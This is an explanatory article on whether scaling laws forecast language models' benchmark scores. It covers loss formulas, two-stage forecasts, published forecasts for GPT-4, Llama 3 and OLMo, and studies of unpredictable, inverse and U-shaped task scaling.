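# Whether scaling laws predict how language models do on real tasks, and what follows for planning training runs

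## What a downstream forecast is and why developers want one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, where it learns to predict each next piece. They then post-train it, by fine-tuning it on examples or applying reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. People judge the result on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code, which researchers call downstream tasks because they come after pretraining. A downstream forecast estimates, before a large training run, how well the resulting model will do on such tasks. The forecaster trains a few small models, measures them, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of the large one.

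Developers want to forecast how a model will perform because training is expensive. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once, so it has to make the right choices beforehand. The experiments that guide those choices now cost more in total than the final run, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Small runs predict a model's loss well, but buyers care about how the model does on real tasks.

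### Loss, perplexity and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over a long stretch of text, usually a validation corpus, which is text the developers held back from training. A lower loss is better. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

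Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The two measures rank models identically as long as the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) stay the same. Neither can be compared directly across tokenizers, because longer tokens mean fewer and harder predictions. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues warn that some of their fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

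Three numbers describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes, and it follows from the other two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

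### The standard loss law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, tokens or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always shrinks the output by a fixed factor; in their fits, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Hoffmann and colleagues, who disagreed with them about how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, trained over 400 models and fitted the form that most later work uses. It often goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

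loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The researcher estimates all five constants (E, A, B, a and b) from the training runs. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. Even this predictor would have some loss because text is not deterministic. For example, many words can properly follow "she was born in". E is therefore the irreducible loss, which is the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, however well trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. These last two terms make up the reducible loss, which developers can lower by spending more on training.

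For worked numbers the original constants are a poor choice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and showed that the printed values fit them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the two reducible terms are about 0.36 each, which gives a loss of 2.53 and a perplexity of 12.6. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and used roughly 4,900 times the compute. Its reducible terms are about 0.08 each, which gives a loss of 1.97 and a perplexity of 7.2. With 70 billion parameters but still only 20 billion tokens, the loss would have been 2.25, and no number of parameters could have brought it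 below 2.17.

Nobody can measure the entropy of text directly, so E is whatever constant makes the curve fit. Two fits to largely the same runs put it at 1.69 and 1.82, and that difference is larger than most of what remains to gain at Chinchilla's scale. The formula also holds only within a limited range. It gives infinite loss at zero data, although a real untrained model has a finite loss. It also implies that extra parameters always help, but a network that is far too big for its dataset can overfit and get worse.

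### Benchmarks and chance level

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school math problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The score is usually accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right.

In the standard procedure for scoring a model on a multiple-choice question, the evaluator computes the probability that the model gives to each listed answer, without having the model write anything. The evaluator ignores all other possible outputs and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out this procedure step by step. Evaluators of finished chat models now tend to have the model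 write out the letter of its choice instead, as the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes, so two published MMLU scores may come from different procedures.

Free-answer benchmarks require the model to produce the answer. On GSM8K, the evaluator checks whether the model's final number exactly matches the correct answer. On HumanEval, the evaluator runs the model's program to see whether it passes a set of tests.

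The two formats differ in their chance level, the score that guessing would get. It is 25% with four choices, 50% with two, and practically zero when the model must write a number or a working program. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) put benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the difference between 100% and the chance level. Chinchilla's average of 67.5% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, becomes about 57%. Because quirks in a benchmark can make guessing score slightly higher or lower than the number of choices implies, the researchers estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained on almost no compute.

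A forecaster can learn very little from a score at chance level. A small model that scores 25% on a four-choice test might be about to improve or might be nowhere near able to do the task, and its score would be the same either way. Researchers call it emergence when a score stays at chance level over a range of model sizes and then rises abruptly.

### Three questions that people run together

"Do scaling laws work?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

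Loss is mostly predictable from scale when the study is done carefully. Marin, a project that publishes its models openly, registered a forecast in advance for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2% of the final loss. Lourie and colleagues studied very small models (4 to 34 million parameters) and could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters (training settings such as learning rate) at each size. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed such studies in *(Mis)Fitting* and traced conflicting conclusions to differences in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method.

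Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show whether loss predicts task scores. Models that reach the same loss tend to reach the same scores if they were trained on the same data, but this can fail when the data differ. Even where loss and scores are related, the relation may be useless for extrapolating to larger models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes some tasks on which scores improve steadily with scale, others on which they level off, and some on which they get worse, even though loss follows a smooth curve.

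A forecaster can predict a score in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as the traditional approach. A direct forecast predicts the score from compute in one step. Krajewski and colleagues prefer the direct forecast because, they argue, each stage of a two-stage forecast adds its own error.

A developer may want to use small runs to predict which of two recipes will do better at larger scale. A recipe here is everything the developer decides about training besides scale, such as the data, architecture and hyperparameters. Ranking recipes can be easier than predicting their scores, because only the order has to be right. If a forecast is five points too high for both recipes, it still ranks them correctly. Ranking can also be harder, because a forecast that is accurate to within one point cannot separate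 two datasets whose results differ by half a point. Ranking may not require a scaling law. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Magnusson and colleagues in which comparing models at one small size picked the best data mix at least as well as extrapolation did.

### The dispute, and what hangs on it

Published studies seem to disagree about how well benchmark scores can be predicted. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took 20 times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on 12 popular benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger than any in their fit, and missed by two points on average, though by more than five on GSM8K.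 But Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 tasks in Gadre's collection and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. The studies share some of the same models but differ in which results they include. Gadre and colleagues averaged over the 17 tasks on which a small model already beat chance by at least ten points, and they acknowledge that individual tasks can be hard to predict. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs at least five points above chance. The optimistic results therefore apply to tasks that small models have begun to solve, while Lourie, Hu and Cho counted all 46 tasks. This difference seems to explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because scores on some of the 28 irregular tasks are noisy or move in the wrong direction rather than merely starting to improve late.

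Developers need a downstream forecast more for some decisions than for others. When they choose a model's size and how long to train it, they rely mainly on the loss law, which is the best-supported link in the forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues used it to plan Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, although Gopher was four times larger and trained with the same compute. When developers choose training data, they have to rank datasets, and loss can give the wrong ranking because the relationship between loss and task score may differ between datasets.

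To decide whether to start a training run at all, a developer needs to know what score to expect from a given compute budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) argues that existing scaling laws do not answer this question. It proposes estimating, for each budget, a score near the top of what post-trained models have reached, instead of the average trend.

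Finally, developers want forecasts to help them decide how to handle dangerous abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that having some idea of a model's abilities before training helps with decisions on safety and deployment. Schaeffer and colleagues add that governments and economists want such forecasts for regulation and taxation, and that a loss figure is hard to translate into harm or lost jobs. Forecasters have the least evidence to use for decisions about danger. A developer worried that the next model will be able to break into computer networks needs a forecast for that one ability, so an accurate average over 17 other tasks helps little. And if every small model fails the test completely, there is no trend in the scores to extend.

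## How to forecast a large model's scores from small ones

A two-stage forecast, from compute to loss and then from loss to score, can use more data than a direct forecast from compute to score. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout a training run, and each checkpoint has its own loss and score. Sixteen small runs can therefore provide more than a thousand points for the curve from loss to score, but only sixteen for a plot of final scores against compute.

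### The procedure

The forecaster starts by training a model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size with the same architecture, tokenizer and training data as the planned model. Their hyperparameters can differ, because larger models usually need a lower learning rate and bigger batches. Each run should complete its own schedule of falling learning rates. A model with badly chosen settings ends at too high a loss, which skews the whole curve fitted to the ladder.

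Next comes the loss fit. If every model in the ladder has the same token-to-parameter ratio as the target, a formula in compute alone will do:

loss = E + A/C^a

Often the ratios differ, because developers train small models far past the compute-optimal point to get a good model that is cheap to run. Two runs with equal compute can then end at different losses. The forecaster can fit the Chinchilla formula, which keeps parameters and tokens apart, or a version of it that Gadre and colleagues derived by assuming that its two exponents are equal. With M for the token-to-parameter ratio, it is:

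loss = E + (a × M^h + b × M^−h) / C^h

The exponent on compute, h, does not depend on M, the number of training tokens per parameter, so training at a higher M moves the curve up or down but leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. The formula, fitted to runs that took 300 times less compute, predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter) to within 0.7%.

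Then the forecaster fits score against loss. The formula of Gadre and colleagues uses the error, meaning the share of wrong answers:

error = e − k × exp(−g × L)

In the formula error = e − k·exp(−gL), L is the loss. The constant e is the error of a model that predicts text very badly, since the exponential term vanishes when L is large. On a four-choice test, e should be near 0.75, the error from guessing, though the fit doesn't require this. The constant k scales the reduction in error below e, and g sets how strongly that reduction depends on loss. When the loss falls by 1/g, the reduction grows by a factor of 2.7. In terms of perplexity, the formula is error = e − k/(perplexity^g).

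Finally, the forecaster puts the target model's compute into the loss fit, then puts the resulting loss into the score fit. The lowest error this procedure can forecast is e − k × exp(−g × E), the score fit's value at the irreducible loss E.

These forecasts assume that models with the same loss and training data get the same scores, whatever their size and length of training. The evidence for this is good. Lourie and colleagues found a single curve relating loss to score for each task, even when they randomized the architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, including those trained on repeated or paraphrased data. Every curve in that paper moved in one direction, but some of Lourie and colleagues' curves are noisy or change direction, which makes them of little use for forecasting even if every model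 lies on them.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer wants to forecast the error on a four-choice test of a model trained with 10^22 FLOPs. Three smaller runs, at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, end at losses of 3.50, 3.16 and 2.89. These losses fit a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.80 and a remainder that shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. The remainder falls from 1.70 at 10^19 FLOPs to about 0.87 at 10^22, so the forecast loss is 2.67. Fitting the three models' test errors gives e = 0.75, k = 4 and g = 1.

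| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | 4 × exp(−loss) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.50 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 10^20 | 3.16 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 10^21 | 2.89 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 10^22 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

The forecast is an error rate of 0.47, or 53% correct. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before (0.34, then 0.27, then 0.22), but the error still falls by about five percentage points each time because, in the formula, error is more sensitive to loss when loss is lower. With these constants, the predicted error cannot fall below about 0.09.

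If the large run ends at a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.67, the loss forecast is off by only 2%, which is respectable. But the error is then 0.487, so the score forecast is off by 1.4 points, a quarter of the improvement the developer expected. The example also makes the method look better than it is, because a curve with three constants can nearly always fit three points exactly. A good fit to this ladder would therefore be no evidence that the curve is right. A real ladder needs more models, preferably with the largest one or two left out of the fit and used to test it.

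### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two predictions. One is the best-known early forecast of a large model's scores, which was made without predicting the loss first. The other was for GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted this loss almost exactly by fitting a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

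The other was for HumanEval, the set of short programming exercises, and used models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It was a direct forecast, from compute to a measure of success:

average of −log(pass rate) = α / C^k

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. Taking its logarithm makes early progress visible, because going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. But the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a problem that some model never solves cannot be included in the average. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

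It also left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and published the plot for only the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to the report, predictions for the other five groups did almost as well. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast.

These predictions deserve some extra credit because the company registered them before training finished. But they forecast the average log pass rate over a group of problems, not GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%. They also left out 15 problems, for which a forecast would have been most informative. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because the report does not disclose the model's size or training compute. The report does include one test, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have predicted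 the wrong direction. The test came from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on, but GPT-4 reversed the downward trend.

### Gadre and colleagues: 104 models and an average of 17 tasks

Gadre and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale but published everything. They first trained 435 models of 10 to 500 million parameters to find good configurations, and kept four, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters. They then trained these four configurations on three collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. With some added models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, this second set had 104 models.

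The forecast used only six of the runs. Five small ones were enough for the loss fit. The score fit also used a run with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute from about 100 to about 1,000 hours on an A100, a data-center chip. The main target, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, took about 20 times as much compute as all six runs together.

On RedPajama, the fitted constants were e = 0.857, k = 2.21 and g = 0.715, which give a predicted average error of about 0.48 for the target model. The forecast missed by 0.05% of the true value, or roughly two hundredths of a percentage point. A miss that small must be partly luck. The same procedure missed by 0.14% on C4 and by 2.94% on RefinedWeb, the latter more than a percentage point. The result also depends heavily on one run. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the miss on RedPajama rises to 10.64%, or around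 five points. The factor of 300 that was good enough for forecasting loss was therefore not good enough for forecasting scores, and the authors advise using more compute for the ladder when the goal is to predict a score.

The tasks come from LLM Foundry, an evaluation collection from the company MosaicML. The small models that had to beat chance by ten points had 154 million parameters, and some had trained on as many as 99 billion tokens. One success among them was enough for a task to qualify. The 17 include:

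- multiple-choice tests of common sense and everyday knowledge, such as HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA and CommonsenseQA;
- reading comprehension, such as SQuAD, CoQA and BoolQ;
- ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage;
- five tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, among them one on closing brackets in the right order.

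HellaSwag appears twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten. MMLU did not qualify because the small models scored no better than chance. Every task has the same weight, so a BIG-bench task with 32 questions counts as much as one with 20,321.

Screening tasks this way is fair because a forecaster has the small models' scores before the large run starts. Even without screening, the average over all 46 tasks was predictable to within 3%, though this is less reassuring than it sounds, as the last part of this section explains.

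### Forecasting through the loss on the answers

Most web text has little to do with any particular test, so a model's loss on web text is only a rough guide to its score. Several groups instead use the task loss, which is the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. One HellaSwag question, for example, is about a woman trying to bathe a dog. The evaluator gives the model the opening and measures how well it predicts the right ending, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again." Dividing the loss by the answer's length in bytes gives bits per byte, which depends less on the tokenizer.

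Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the largest extrapolation of this kind. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs and picked out the compute-optimal ones. It fitted a straight line to task loss against training compute, then a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to accuracy against task loss. The small models alone would have shown only the lower part of the sigmoid, so Meta added its older and stronger Llama 2 models to that fit. It then forecast the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast was slightly too low.

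This is an impressive distance to extrapolate, but the published evidence covers only one benchmark, ARC Challenge. That benchmark is also an easy test of the forecast, because the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% on it after post-training, and a sigmoid is so flat near the top that even a sizable error in the predicted loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. Using Llama 2 models adds another risk, because they had different training data and a different tokenizer, while the evidence for a single curve from loss to score comes from models trained on the same data.

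Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported prediction errors for eight benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their ladder of small models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the scores of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The 16 small runs together used 3.2% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model and less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined.

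They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, which worked well within the ladder, with average misses of 0.2% to 1.2%. For the score fit they used about 1,400 checkpoints. They smoothed the noise with a moving average, discarded the first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible at the top. For MMLU the result was:

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

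L is the task loss. At high loss the formula gives an accuracy of 26%, close to chance, and at a loss of 0.62 it gives an accuracy halfway between 26% and 100%. The table shows the errors of the chained forecasts in percentage points of accuracy. It includes a variant in which Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on C4, a dataset of general web text.

| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
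|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Predictions based on task loss were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four benchmarks they were within about two points. On the two ARC tests they were off by eight to eleven points because the fit predicted too high a loss. Meta's one published success was on ARC Challenge, so an accurate forecast on a benchmark with one ladder of small models doesn't guarantee the same with another.

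The C4 loss had a lower average miss for both targets, thanks to the ARC tests. The paper still recommends the task loss, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so the least noise, and because the loss on web text probably would not work for tasks from other domains. Those are decent reasons, but eight benchmarks and two closely related targets are too few to establish which loss is better for forecasting.

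An error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy more where the sigmoid is steeper. At the steepest point of the fitted HellaSwag curve, an error of 0.01 in the task loss shifts the accuracy by 2.3 points. On CommonsenseQA the same error shifts it by half a point, so the accuracy forecast for the 13-billion-parameter model was within four points even though the forecast of the task loss was off by 18.5%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a two-stage forecast on a ladder called Delphi. The target, at 10^23 FLOPs, was close to the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy.

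Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that a forecaster could check beforehand. They measured how much the task loss jittered over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder run. Across ten tasks, this jitter correlated strongly (0.82) with the error of the score fit on the 7-billion-parameter target. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the most jitter and by far the worst fit. Over the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.3. Jitter is easy to measure and worth checking, but on this evidence it would not have singled out the ARC tests.

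The advice on how to use compute is better supported. Cutting the ladder of small models to 0.1% of the target model's compute raised the prediction error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12% of the true score. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The full ladder also predicted the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model fairly well, with errors within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, even though that model was trained with about seven times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter one.

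All these figures come from evaluations that compare the probabilities of the full answers. When the model has to pick a letter instead, small models guess, so the ladder can't be used to forecast the large model's score. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast letter-format MMLU to within half a point, but only by fitting the score curve to checkpoints from the target's own training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, those checkpoints ran to about halfway through training, when the developer has already spent about half the money.

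The method has changed little since. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, built on Meta's version but started from a target score, that of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of 22 tasks called CORE. They fitted results from small models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, then used the fits to find a model size and training budget that should reach the target. The resulting model had 7.4 billion parameters and used eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they forecast a score of 0.384 and got 0.387.

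### Why an average is easier to forecast than a task

CORE and the headline result of Gadre and colleagues are both averages across tasks. Their method was much less accurate when they applied it to single tasks. The table shows how far off each prediction was for the 6.9-billion-parameter target model, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
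|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The single-task forecasts are unstable as well as inaccurate. Dropping the 1.4-billion-parameter run from the fit cuts the error for HellaSwag on RefinedWeb from 82% to 7%, but raises the error for OpenBookQA on C4 from 17% to 96%. Including another run should not make a sound forecast that much worse, as it did for HellaSwag.

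Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks, partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks each typically miss by eight points and their errors are independent, the average will typically miss by eight divided by the square root of 17, or about two points. In practice the errors cancel only partly, because a mistake in the loss forecast shifts every task's forecast in the same direction. Gadre and colleagues also fitted their curve to scores that were already averaged, which had removed much of the noise.

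Averaging also hides the shape of the individual curves. If accuracy on ten tasks jumps from 25% to 75%, each at a different amount of compute, the average rises in ten steps of five points and looks like a smooth trend. A forecaster could extend that trend quite accurately without knowing which task will jump next. The average over the 46-task collection similarly combines curves of different shapes. ARC-Easy follows the exponential curve, a BIG-bench task on computer-science algorithms improves in a sudden step, and MathQA stays around chance.

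Tasks on which every model guesses also make the average easier to predict, because they add a constant to it. The good result for all 46 tasks is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. An unexpected score on one task also has little effect on the average. With 17 tasks, a surprise of 17 points on one of them moves the average by one point.

Gadre and colleagues reported the error in the forecast of the mean score, so misses in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel. The 3.8 points that Bhagia and colleagues reported is the mean size of the misses on separate tasks, with no such canceling. Their figure looks worse, but forecasting each task separately is harder. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also averages the sizes of separate misses, and reports 3.56 points over 66 tasks for a standard S-shaped curve and 1.99 for a neural network trained to make the forecasts. A developer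 who cares about one particular task should expect a miss of about 3.5 to 4 points on a typical benchmark, and be prepared for one of ten points or more.

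## Checking whether a task improves predictably

Before fitting a curve to a task's scores, a forecaster can plot the scores against loss to see whether there is a trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho did this for the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' collection, using results that were already public. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other 28, it fluctuated, stalled, jumped or got worse. Lourie, Hu and Cho did not measure how often downstream forecasts succeed, though other researchers have since quoted the 39% as that rate. The actual rate could be higher or lower.

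The paper has two versions. The first preprint, from July 2025, names the kinds of irregular behavior without defining them. The version published that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, defines each kind and explains how the researchers fitted their curves. Both report 18 predictable tasks.

### Six patterns

In the best case, a simple transformation turns the relation between loss and score into a straight line:

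transformed score = a × transformed loss + b

In the formula of Gadre and colleagues, for example, the untransformed error is a linear function of the transformed loss, exp(−g × L). A line fitted to the small models should then pass through the large ones too. This fails if the curve has a structural break, a point beyond which a different function describes the data, because small models on one side of the break give no information about the other side.

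Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks into six groups by what happens to the score as the loss falls:

- Predictable: the score rises, without too much variation around the trend. ARC-Easy, the school science test, behaves like this.
- Inverse: the score falls.
- Nonmonotonic: the score switches between rising and falling. CommonsenseQA does so in this collection.
- Noisy: the score rises overall, but individual models land far from the trend.
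- Trendless: the score is flat, or so scattered that no trend is visible. MathQA, a test of math word problems, hovers around chance.
- Breakthrough: the score starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. The BIG-bench task on computer-science algorithms has this step shape.

The published text assigns CommonsenseQA to its group. The examples for the predictable, trendless and breakthrough groups come from Gadre and colleagues' description of their own plots, and that description matches the definitions. The text gives only the total number of irregular tasks, 28, so their division among the five groups has to be read from the plots.

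Some of the irregularity probably comes from short tests. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. On a 32-question test, each answer is worth three points, and a model whose true ability is 50% will often score nine points higher or lower by luck. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, the comparable shift is half a point. The scatter between models should be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since every model answers the same questions. Even so, scores on a short test can look noisy or trendless while the underlying ability grows steadily.

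The researchers also fitted the exponential formula to each task and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the curve, and 0 means that the curve predicts no better than the average score. They allowed only positive values of k and g, so the curve can rise or stay flat as the loss falls, but not decline. If scores on a task steadily get worse, the best fit is a flat line with an R² of about 0. A task with no trend also gets an R² of about 0, so readers can't tell from R² alone whether a model is getting worse or just not improving.

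### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

The best-known examples of inverse scaling come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that invited people to submit tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The organizers tested the tasks on paid online volunteers and found that many were easy for people. For most of the winning tasks, the downward trend appeared in a majority of the model families tested, so the pattern isn't limited to one developer's models. The contest can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were deliberately looking for examples of it.

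*Inverse Scaling* proposes four causes. A model may repeat a memorized passage instead of following the prompt's instruction. Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, tests for this by asking for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar last word. A model may also imitate undesirable patterns in its training data, or solve an easier task that resembles the real one. Finally, the worked examples in a prompt may be correct but misleading. With the first two causes, it is fairly natural for the score to fall as the loss improves, because remembering common sayings and reproducing common patterns help a model predict ordinary text.

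A downward trend can also reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of the 11 winning tasks on larger models, up to Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and about 4.5 times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, scores fell and then rose again. A forecaster who extended the contest's trends to PaLM would have wrongly predicted a decline on those six.

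Under the easier-task explanation, scores can follow a U-shape as models grow even if none of the models' abilities gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test offers two statements and asks which one is not true. A small model that knows nothing scores 50%. A medium model recognizes the true statement 80% of the time, but takes account of the word "not" only 10% of the time. It answers correctly when it gets both steps right or both wrong, so it scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. A large model that gets the two steps right 95% and 90% of the time scores 86%. Both abilities improve with each increase in size, but the score drops by 24 points and then climbs by 60.

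The prompt also affects the trend. In the same experiments, adding a single worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task that had still shown inverse scaling. When the example also included intermediate reasoning steps, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with scale instead.

Each label in Lourie, Hu and Cho's six groups therefore describes a task over a certain range of models and under a certain prompt. Performance on a task labelled inverse may follow a U-shaped curve, falling over the range tested and rising again with larger models. A task labelled trendless may turn out to be a breakthrough task, where performance stays flat and then improves sharply, but nobody can tell this from the flat part alone.

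### The same scores against a different validation corpus

The horizontal axis of these plots is loss, which depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho took models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, and plotted the models' scores on HellaSwag and CoQA (a test of answering questions in conversation) against their loss on C4. They then plotted the same scores against loss on computer code, using a validation set that covers 100 programming languages.

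| Task | Against loss on C4 | Against loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training corpora look equal | Training on C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | Training on RedPajama looks better | Training on C4 looks better |

Here, one corpus "looks better" than another if models trained on it reach the same score at a higher loss. Every column uses the same models and test scores, so only the horizontal positions of the points differ.

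The likely reason is that C4 is filtered English web text with little code, while RedPajama includes a good deal of code. Models trained on C4 therefore predict code badly, however well they handle English. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models both score 40% on CoQA. The one trained on C4 has a loss of 3.0 on C4 and 3.4 on code, and the one trained on RedPajama has a loss of 3.1 on C4 and 2.2 on code. If the better corpus is the one whose model reaches 40% at a higher loss, RedPajama is slightly better judged by C4 loss, but C4 is much better judged by code loss. Neither comparison shows which corpus gives a better CoQA score for the same compute, which is what a developer would want to know.

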